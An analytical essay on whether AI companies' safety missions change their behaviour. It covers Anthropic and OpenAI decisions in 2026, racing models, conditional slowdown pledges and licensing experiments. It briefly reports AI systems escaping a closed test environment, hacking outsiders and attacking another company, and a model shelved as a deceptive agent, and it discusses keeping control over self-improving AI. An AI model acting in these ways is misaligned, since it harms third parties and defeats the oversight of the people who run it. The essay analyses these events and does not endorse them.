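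The refusal is evidence that Anthropic would give up money to limit what a customer could do with its models. It did not require Anthropic to train them more slowly or release them later. A company could be firm about surveillance and still take large risks in a race to build more capable systems, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training two days before the refusal.

### Mythos and the biologists

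Anthropic did delay a release that spring. Amodei says the company first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, in February 2026. Anthropic waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against criminal use, to release them to customers in general. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who protect computer systems from attack (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

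This resembles the invented case of the hacking model, except that the testers got about four months instead of eight weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. The delay therefore used up roughly half of Anthropic's lead over that one competitor.

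A four-month wait may also have helped Anthropic in other ways. Serving a very large model to millions of customers takes many chips, and Anthropic was short of them. A crime wave carried out with Claude would have exposed the company to lawsuits and new regulation. Restricting the model also advertised how powerful it was. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei cites cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some of which the public cannot see, forced several of them.

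Customers notice Anthropic's restrictions on biology every day. Amodei says the company's models refuse so many biology questions that biologists joke about it and competitors use the refusals to win sales. To justify the strictness, he cites worrying results from trials of whether the models help people make biological weapons, and possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic detected and blocked. Fear of liability could also explain some of the strictness, but it does not easily explain why Anthropic would be stricter than competitors who face the same courts.

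### Two lists of nine actions

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed what Anthropic had done over the previous year and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was. Amodei replied on 21 October with his own list, and the two reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

Four of Calvin's nine items concern growth. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and says that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concern Anthropic's rules: version 3 of the scaling policy, and a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. The other three concern politics. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood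 as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. It also said that "you can’t do safety from second place", and it circulated a draft bill that many safety advocates disliked.

Amodei listed the Mythos delay, the biological safeguards and the dispute with the Pentagon. He also cited Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports and for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. His other examples were the company's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, its detailed safety reports, its gift of stock to a public benefit fund, and his own essay on AI policy. He argued that these pro-safety actions "far outweigh" Calvin's examples.

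Amodei replied that Calvin's four items about growth were ordinary business and came before his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He defended the two rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the three political items and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better.

The draft bill is the most serious of the three, because a federal law would bind every company for years. In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, and would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says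 the draft arguably made blocking a model legally harder than it is now, and concludes that business interests had won.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He also said that Anthropic had taken its risk threshold from California law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the text. Anthropic might have written much the same draft whether it was trying to get a bill through a divided Congress or to protect its releases. The contrast with Amodei's June essay is still awkward for the company,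 because it gave up little by publishing the essay, while the bill's wording would have determined when a court could stop Claude.

Counting items cannot settle the disagreement, since one $500 billion programme may matter more than several safety reports. More fundamentally, Amodei and Calvin disagree about what growth is evidence of. Amodei says the race to the top works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. By that reasoning, a new chip team serves the mission just as a delayed release does. Calvin sees the same team as a reason to doubt the mission. If both restraint and expansion count in favour of a mission, hardly anything a company does can count against it.

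Amodei's answer about timing is testable. If Anthropic's growth items date from before he changed his mind, its spending on faster AI research should fall, or at least grow more slowly, after September 2026. Its existing commitments to buy computing power will leave it less freedom to slow down than the essay implies.

### Sorting the actions by cost

The table below rates the main actions that either company could cite as evidence of its commitment to safety. The ratings are rough judgements. Actions near the top were expensive and are hard to explain by other motives.

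| Action | Cost to the company | Other motives | How well they explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | High: a contract worth up to $200 million and a threat to far more business | Reputation with customers and staff | Poorly |
| Anthropic delays Mythos | High: perhaps half its lead over one Chinese competitor | Shortage of chips, fear of lawsuits, publicity | Partly |
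| Anthropic restricts biology questions | Moderate, but continuing: lost sales | Fear of lawsuits | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses its largest training run | Unknown, possibly high | Need to secure its own systems | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Moderate: a few weeks without a new flagship | Customers dislike deceptive agents; public pressure | Fairly well |
| Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Moderate: lost sales | Goodwill in Washington; fear that rivals will copy its models | Fairly well |
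| Anthropic gives stock to a public benefit fund | High: about $75 billion at the offer price | Public goodwill | Partly, but the gift has little to do with risk |
| OpenAI postpones its share listing | Low, by Altman's account | Keeping its finances private | Well |
| Anthropic supports SB 53 | Low: it already published much of what the law requires | Rivals must bear the same costs | Well |

SB 53 deserves a higher rating if Amodei is right that supporting it was politically perilous. He says Anthropic also argued for a stronger version than California passed. However, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of working to weaken regulation and of taking positions that "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". Both accounts could be true if they describe different bills.

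Considering only the companies' sacrifices would also make them seem more willing to make sacrifices than they are. Breaking the Superalignment pledge and withdrawing the promise to stop training were profitable because they freed chips and time, and a company has no reason to put such decisions on its own list.

### Companies with other missions

Another approach is to compare companies whose missions differ. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose head called for a pause in reply to Zuckerberg, publishes an AI Safety Index for this kind of comparison. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and a questionnaire that some companies did not return. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in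 each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Stated purpose, in brief | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible AI for humanity's long-term benefit | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Responsible AI to benefit humanity | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | D | 1.17 |
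| Z.ai (China) | AGI to benefit humanity | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | D | 1.10 |

Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored slightly lower. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

Among the five American and British companies, the three that promise to benefit humanity scored highest. This is weak evidence that missions are related to scores. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so these three would take the top places one time in ten by chance. Z.ai also does not fit the pattern, since its purpose is almost the same as OpenAI's but its score is less than half as high.

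For the most part, the experts could grade only what companies disclosed. A company that publishes a long safety framework and ignores it may score higher than one that tests carefully and publishes little. xAI, for example, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and produced one in August. It broke a promise, but the delay is only weak evidence of how safe its models were in the meantime. The edition also came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy, the Mythos delay and OpenAI's summer pauses and reorganisations.

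Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, the effect of the mission would be unclear because the companies differ in so many other ways. One person controls Meta and another controls xAI, while nobody has sole control of the other three. That difference separates the high scores from the low ones as well as the missions do. The experience of their safety researchers or the kinds of customers they serve might do so too. With five companies and a dozen plausible causes, several will fit the ranking by luck, and no calculation can show which of them matters. Shared causes also complicate the comparison. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* notes that regulation affecting every company could explain why rivals adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI, for instance, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

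Following one company over time removes some of these differences. OpenAI's Charter stated the same mission in 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the Superalignment team could not get its chips, while in 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run and shelved a finished model. The unchanged mission cannot by itself explain why the company's conduct changed. Over those two years OpenAI acquired a safety committee with the power to halt releases, its agents attacked another company, and its models became much more capable. Any of these could have made caution more attractive to people at OpenAI, whether or not they had ever believed in the mission.

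## The argument that a careful organisation must build dangerous technology

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both compete to build the most capable models. They reconcile the two with the argument for taking part, the claim that a careful organisation should build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway. In a company's own voice, the argument runs:

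1. The technology is coming whether or not we build it.
2. How dangerous it is will depend on who leads its development.
3. We are more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
4. Leading gives us influence over what rivals and governments do.

If all four premises are true, a careful organisation makes a catastrophe less likely by joining the race.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thinks developers' choices affect the risks, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

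The fourth premise is the basis of Anthropic's race to the top. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". One of those forces is recruitment. Amodei said in November that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He also expects customers and the press to put similar pressure on rivals, and other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

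### When joining lowers the risk

In a hypothetical example, the companies already competing have a combined 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful newcomer has a 40% chance of taking the lead, and if it did, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 5%. If only the leader's risk counts, the newcomer's entry lowers the total risk from 10% to 8%. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

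| Case | Calculation | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals alone | 10% | 10% |
| The newcomer joins | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% | 8% |
| Its entry also speeds up the race, adding three points to everyone's risk | 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 13% | 11% |
| It speeds up nobody, but its true risk is 9% | 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 10% | 9.6% |
| It speeds up the race by three points, but its example takes three points off rivals' risk | 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 10% | 9.2% |

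If the newcomer doesn't make its rivals safer, it breaks even when its entry adds two points to everyone's risk. If its true risk is 9%, the gain is only 0.4 points, and speeding up the race even slightly would cancel it. The last row shows why the race to the top is so important to Anthropic's case. A company that adds three points of risk by speeding up the race can still do good overall, but only if it makes its rivals noticeably safer.

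The reduction in risk from joining depends on how much safer the newcomer is than its rivals, and hardly at all on how dangerous either is. If rivals carried a 50% risk and the newcomer 40%, joining would cut the total risk by four points, twice as much as in the first example. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This does not follow from the argument for taking part, under which Anthropic should continue for as long as it was the least dangerous company in the race. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was closer to this reasoning when the company dropped its promise to stop training. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

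The same calculation can also justify skipping tests. Suppose the newcomer, whose own risk is 5%, has fallen behind and has only a 20% chance of leading. It then lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If skipping some tests would raise its own risk to 7% but its chance of leading to 50%, it would lower the total risk by 1.5 percentage points. Managers who cared only about humanity's safety would therefore have a reason to skip the tests.

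### The racing model

Companies choose how careful to be, partly in response to their rivals, whereas the example treats each company's risk as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how companies make that choice.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A larger µ makes skill matter more to the result, relative to cutting corners.

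A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they keep complete safety.

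Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
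| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. So does information, compared with complete ignorance, because a team that learns it is weak or has a close competitor knows it must take risks to win. The effect of extra teams can reverse when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and about 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

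These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The model also gives every team the same values and leaves out laws, published safety methods and anything else through which one team could make another safer, so it can't test the fourth premise. But it does give some reason to doubt the third. In the model, competition limits how careful a team can be, so a newcomer that plans for a 5% risk may have to accept a higher one once it is competing. Its arrival also leads the others to take fewer precautions, even if it makes no technical progress that they can use.

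In the model, a mission can also matter by casting rivals as a threat to humanity, which raises enmity (e). People who think the wrong winner would be a disaster will accept a lot of risk to prevent it. Amodei's statement that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" implies high enmity towards one group of competitors. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a careful rival implies low enmity, and if every team felt that way about every other, none would have a reason to skimp on safety.

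### Would others build it anyway?

The first premise, that the technology will arrive whether or not a careful organisation builds it, is hard to deny outright. Several companies in at least two countries are building frontier models, and no single company could stop development by quitting. But the danger may depend on when the technology arrives, which the premise does not address.

American companies usually point to competition from China. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If that is right, American companies drive part of the race that each describes as outside its control, though Chinese companies would not necessarily stop. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting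 to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume slowly if the negotiations failed.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He and Lifland disagree partly about China, but more about how hard the technical problem is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a careful company could make good use of a small lead, but if the problem takes ten years to solve, a lead of a few months would help little, however responsible the company is.

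### A company's opinion of its own caution

Every company that uses the argument has to estimate its own risk and has strong reasons to estimate low. Amodei holds that good choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, contends that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is a reason to ask for outside evidence, though an interested party can still be right. The little evidence available includes the Future of Life Institute's index, which gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. That supports the claim that it is more careful than its rivals, but it scored no higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people, which is the danger the argument mostly concerns.

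Even if nobody were biased, honest mistakes would distort which groups join a race. Imagine ten groups considering whether to start an AI company. Each company would in fact carry a 9% risk, but none of the groups can measure this precisely. Eight estimate their risk at between 7% and 13% and decide that joining would do too little good. The other two join because they mistakenly estimate 5%. Companies that enter a race because they believe they would be more careful than others will therefore tend to be the ones that overrate their own caution.

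The industry's history fits this pattern well. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI's leaders, and Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Each group could give a reasonable account of why the existing companies were not careful enough, but each also added another competitor to the race. Anthropic may well have been right about OpenAI, but the third premise cannot have been true of all of them, since each claimed to be a better choice than the others.

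A new company also changes its rivals by hiring from them. If the newcomer in the example recruited its rivals' most cautious researchers, and this raised the rivals' risk from 10% to 12%, the total risk would be 9.2% instead of 8%, before counting any acceleration.

### Faster rivals and earlier benefits

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". ChatGPT is the best-known example. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a public competitor, Bard, within ten weeks. Without ChatGPT, Google might still have released a chatbot in 2023, but probably not in such a hurry.

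Nobody has comparable evidence for Anthropic, or a good estimate of how much any company's entry has added to the risk. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety standards, and encourages rivals to join both. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how high those standards are. He thinks Anthropic's are still "woefully inadequate", in which case rivals who copy them gain little safety to offset the extra speed.

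A defender of taking part can also argue that faster development saves lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay means 20 million more deaths. But cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

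Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. If the disaster would kill 80 million people instead of everyone, a year's delay would have to lower its probability by 25 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. People who expect AI to cause serious but limited harm can reasonably be impatient, while those who fear extinction should accept long delays for small improvements in safety, especially if they count future generations. Many people who argue publicly about the pace of AI don't say which disaster they have in mind.

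### Influence on rivals and laws

Anthropic has some evidence of influence. It published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and by the Paris AI summit in February 2025 more than 16 companies had committed to similar plans, according to Anthropic. However, the British and South Korean governments had asked companies for those commitments before an earlier summit in Seoul, so Anthropic's example was at most one of the causes. The framework did give the governments an example to cite, and a company that wasn't developing frontier models might have found it harder to show that such a policy was commercially viable.

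Amodei's evidence about recruits is more direct but comes only from him. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits.

Influence can also lower standards. Fortune reported that after version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was committed to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If every company promises to match the others, they can all keep the promise without improving. And if rivals copied Anthropic's framework when it was strict, they may also copy the less demanding version.

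Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, although Anthropic told the public that "you can't do safety from second place". A leading company could therefore wait for better safeguards, fall slightly behind for a while, and keep much of its influence over hiring, customers and lawmakers. The argument for taking part then supports having a frontier company much more strongly than it supports spending whatever is necessary to stay in front.

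### "We will slow if others do"

In 2026 the companies began to answer these objections with a conditional promise. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might make it harder for people to keep control. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to the passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", The Decoder reported.

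Employees took up the idea in Pacing the Frontier, a statement published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. By the next day, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later put the number above 1,300 and listed Amodei as a signatory. That headline goes further than the statement, whose signatories asked for the means to slow AI down if necessary.

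Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which any laboratory that slowed down alone would be worse off. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but it is also true of the assurance game, which needs a different remedy. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| The company's choice | If its rival slows | If its rival races |
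| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It will promise to slow if others do and then break the promise, so only a penalty can help. A fine worth more than 2 for racing would make both companies slow. In the assurance game, a company prefers to slow if its rival does, but it will slow only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too. Good verification could provide that confidence without a penalty.

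When a company says it would gladly slow down if others did, it is claiming to be in an assurance game. That may be true of people who fear losing control of AI, but investors and managers who expect to win a vast market may prefer to race even if others slow down. Since a company can't be sure which preference its rivals have, even two companies that would sincerely slow down together may keep racing.

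### What the companies offered by November

On the first weekend of September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company published, at the same time, an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research. A company would act this way if it wanted a slowdown but would not begin one alone, or if it did not want one.

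Amodei's September essay divides a slowdown into three steps. The first is to admit embedded outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic has promised permanent access whatever its rivals do. The second, common standards and limits on the pace of progress, needs the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries, and the third needs the cooperation of authoritarian governments. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and competition law does restrict agreements between competitors.

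The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October is less encouraging. In September Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, which it calls "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will otherwise pace its development only if the whole industry does. The warning may be partly a legal precaution, but investors who bought shares on that description will expect the company to attempt recursive self-improvement.

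On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went somewhat further and announced an experiment in which the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

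Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The group also estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. They suggest that the six-week delay is better as a costly signal than as a way to gain time, and that the shorter wait is the more useful safety measure.

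OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman, Brockman and the company write that keeping people in control is "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They want companies to agree on limits that loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and to exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

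That sentence contradicts the pure form of the argument for taking part, which holds that a company should keep building as long as its rivals would do worse. OpenAI gave some evidence that it was serious. It said that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

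### Making the promise believable

A conditional promise needs a trigger that outsiders can recognise. Anthropic's June version applies when other developers "at or near the frontier" slow down, and Anthropic could refuse to slow by pointing to one company it considered close enough to matter. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it mainly reflects the first stage of training. Later training, which teaches a model to act as an agent, can make it much more dangerous without improving the score. A workable agreement would name the companies it covers and combine several tests, including tests of the model's hacking ability and of how well people can monitor it.

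Companies must also be able to see whether their rivals are complying. The State of Brand, a website, called Anthropic's June promise "the cheapest kind of safety pledge" because it depends on verification systems that do not exist and that, by Anthropic's own account, could take well over a decade to build. The website was right that the promise did not restrain Anthropic at the time, but it misread the condition as requiring rivals to slow first. Anthropic had offered to slow alongside them. Embedded evaluators could start work much sooner, at least in countries whose governments cooperate. Amodei compares them to the officials whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If evaluators reported only whether a company was within the limits, and not how capable its models were, they would also avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in sharing information.

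Companies can rewrite their own promises, as Anthropic did with version 3 of its scaling policy, so a promise that somebody else can enforce is worth more. Amodei now proposes a law barring companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend this period. Lifland expects the law to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and thinks the period should be longer. A law with large enough penalties would also solve the prisoner's dilemma, at least among American companies. But a law that the companies helped to write could be weak, so their lobbying over its details will be better evidence of their intentions than their support for the principle.

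Until such a law exists, companies can make their promises more believable by preparing to keep them. A company that expects to slow down would negotiate the right to postpone chip deliveries and tell shareholders in advance that it might give up its lead. It could also let its evaluators publish their findings without its approval. Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a small but useful test if the evaluators report on it, especially if a competitor releases a stronger model soon after the wait begins.

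## Experiments on whether a good cause makes people behave worse

The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit will still depend on the company's engineers to run tests properly and report bad results. Working for a good cause might make those engineers more scrupulous or make them feel entitled to cut corners, and psychologists have a theory for each effect.

Moral licensing predicts worse behaviour. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, by Ong and colleagues, describes two versions of it. In one, people treat good deeds as credits that permit later bad ones. In the other, a good deed is a credential that changes how people interpret later behaviour. A safety researcher might skip a test because she has already done her share for humanity, or because, given her record, neither she nor anyone else would think her careless.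 People may also take credit for their group's good deeds, so an employer's mission could license its staff to behave worse.

The theory of moral consistency predicts that a good cause makes people behave better. People feel uncomfortable when they act against their self-image, which they form partly from what they already do. An engineer who sees herself as someone who protects the public would find it harder to excuse skipping a test.

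### A gift to charity that increased shirking

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, looked for licensing among people who did not know they were in an experiment. They posed as an employer on Amazon Mechanical Turk and offered most workers $1.20 to type out ten short passages from old German books. The workers were in the United States and India, so most of them probably found typing German tedious.

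Workers could cheat in two ways. They received a tenth of their pay as soon as they accepted the job, and could keep it without finishing. They could also skip any passage without losing pay by reporting it as unreadable, although nine in ten were easy to read. List and Momeni approved everyone's submission on the site before the job began, so cheating could not damage a worker's rating.

After accepting the job, some randomly chosen workers read that the company would give the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. Others read the same message with the added phrase "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". A third group read the plain message before deciding whether to take the job, and a comparison group read nothing about charity.

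| What workers read | Falsely called a passage unreadable | Took the advance without finishing | Did either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about charity | 5.6% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| The company gives | 7.3% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| The company gives on workers' behalf | 10.1% | 17.4% | 27.1% |
| The company gives (read before accepting) | 7.6% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Among all workers who read a charity message after accepting the job, 25.9% shirked, 24% more than in the comparison group. The later journal version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports that 24% and a total of more than 1,500 workers, while the summary of the 2017 working paper reports 20% and more than 3,000. The larger total includes groups that List and Momeni hired for other comparisons. The 24% figure comes from three groups with 1,514 workers in total.

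The 24% increase amounts to only one extra shirker for every 20 workers. Only the message that credited the workers had a clear effect by itself. The increase under the plain message could plausibly be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two messages. The extra shirkers also seem to have dodged relatively few passages, since the average shirker dodged 7.4 without a charity message and 6.6 with one.

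List and Momeni favour licensing as the explanation, but they acknowledge that workers may have assumed a charitable employer would be lenient. In that case, the message changed how likely workers thought they were to get caught, not how they felt about behaving badly.

The fourth group most closely resembles the staff of AI companies, because recruits to these companies know the mission before they apply. Workers in this group did not clearly shirk more or less than those in the comparison group. But about 95% of workers took the job whether or not they had read about the charity, so the experiment is weak evidence about the kind of person a mission attracts.

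List and Momeni also moved money from wages to charity while keeping the total budget fixed. The share of workers who shirked rose from 19.8% when they paid $1.26 and donated nothing to 30% when they paid $0.90 and donated the rest. Lower pay could account for much of that rise, but an employer that pays less because it has a good cause would face the combined effect of the lower pay and the cause.

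### Free glasses that reduced lying

Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired 697 people on the same site to make five market-research calls each for an eyewear company. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, and the others read about a two-for-one offer. Some workers in each group also signed a pledge to report their calls honestly.

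Burbano and Chiles could check whether workers made their calls because they owned all the phone numbers, made sure that nobody answered, and gave each worker an identifying number to read out in every voicemail. The workers had no reason to think anyone could check. About 45% of them reported completing all five calls without attempting any.

On average, workers falsely claimed 2.5 voicemails. The free glasses alone reduced that number by about 0.65 and the honesty pledge alone by about 0.54, so their effects were similar. Combining them reduced it only slightly more. Neither reduced the number of workers who invented survey answers to claim a bonus, a more serious lie. If the same is true of safety work, a mission might stop an engineer from exaggerating how many tests she ran but not from fabricating a result.

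In a second experiment reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 people to copy text into five websites. In the comparison group, 22.0% skipped at least one site, compared with 18.8% of workers who read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to good causes and 20.4% of those who read that it valued honesty and fairness. Without adjustment, these differences could be due to chance, but the evidence for an effect of the giving message was stronger after Burbano and Chiles adjusted for workers' characteristics.

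The messages had almost no additional effect when workers also read that the employer would check 5% of the jobs. Burbano and Chiles suspect that the checks undermined trust, and workers who expected checks were less likely to agree that the employer trusted them (72% against 78%). But the threat of checks alone reduced false bonus claims from 10.7% to 6.9%, slightly more than either message did alone. A company that had to choose between checking its engineers' test reports and reminding them of the mission would do better to check the reports.

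### Credit, meaning and disbelief

Burbano and Chiles attribute the conflict between the two sets of results to wording. List and Momeni found a clear increase in shirking only when they credited the gift to the workers, whereas the eyewear company took the credit itself. Companies typically take the credit in their mission statements too, but a manager who tells engineers that they personally are saving humanity is closer to the wording that credited the workers. This explanation is plausible, but List and Momeni compared the two wordings directly and found no clear difference.

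The comparison groups also differed. Burbano and Chiles gave every worker a message about the company's motto, so only the content of the message varied. List and Momeni's comparison group read no message, so part of the effect they found might come from reading a company's praise of itself, whether or not it mentioned a good cause.

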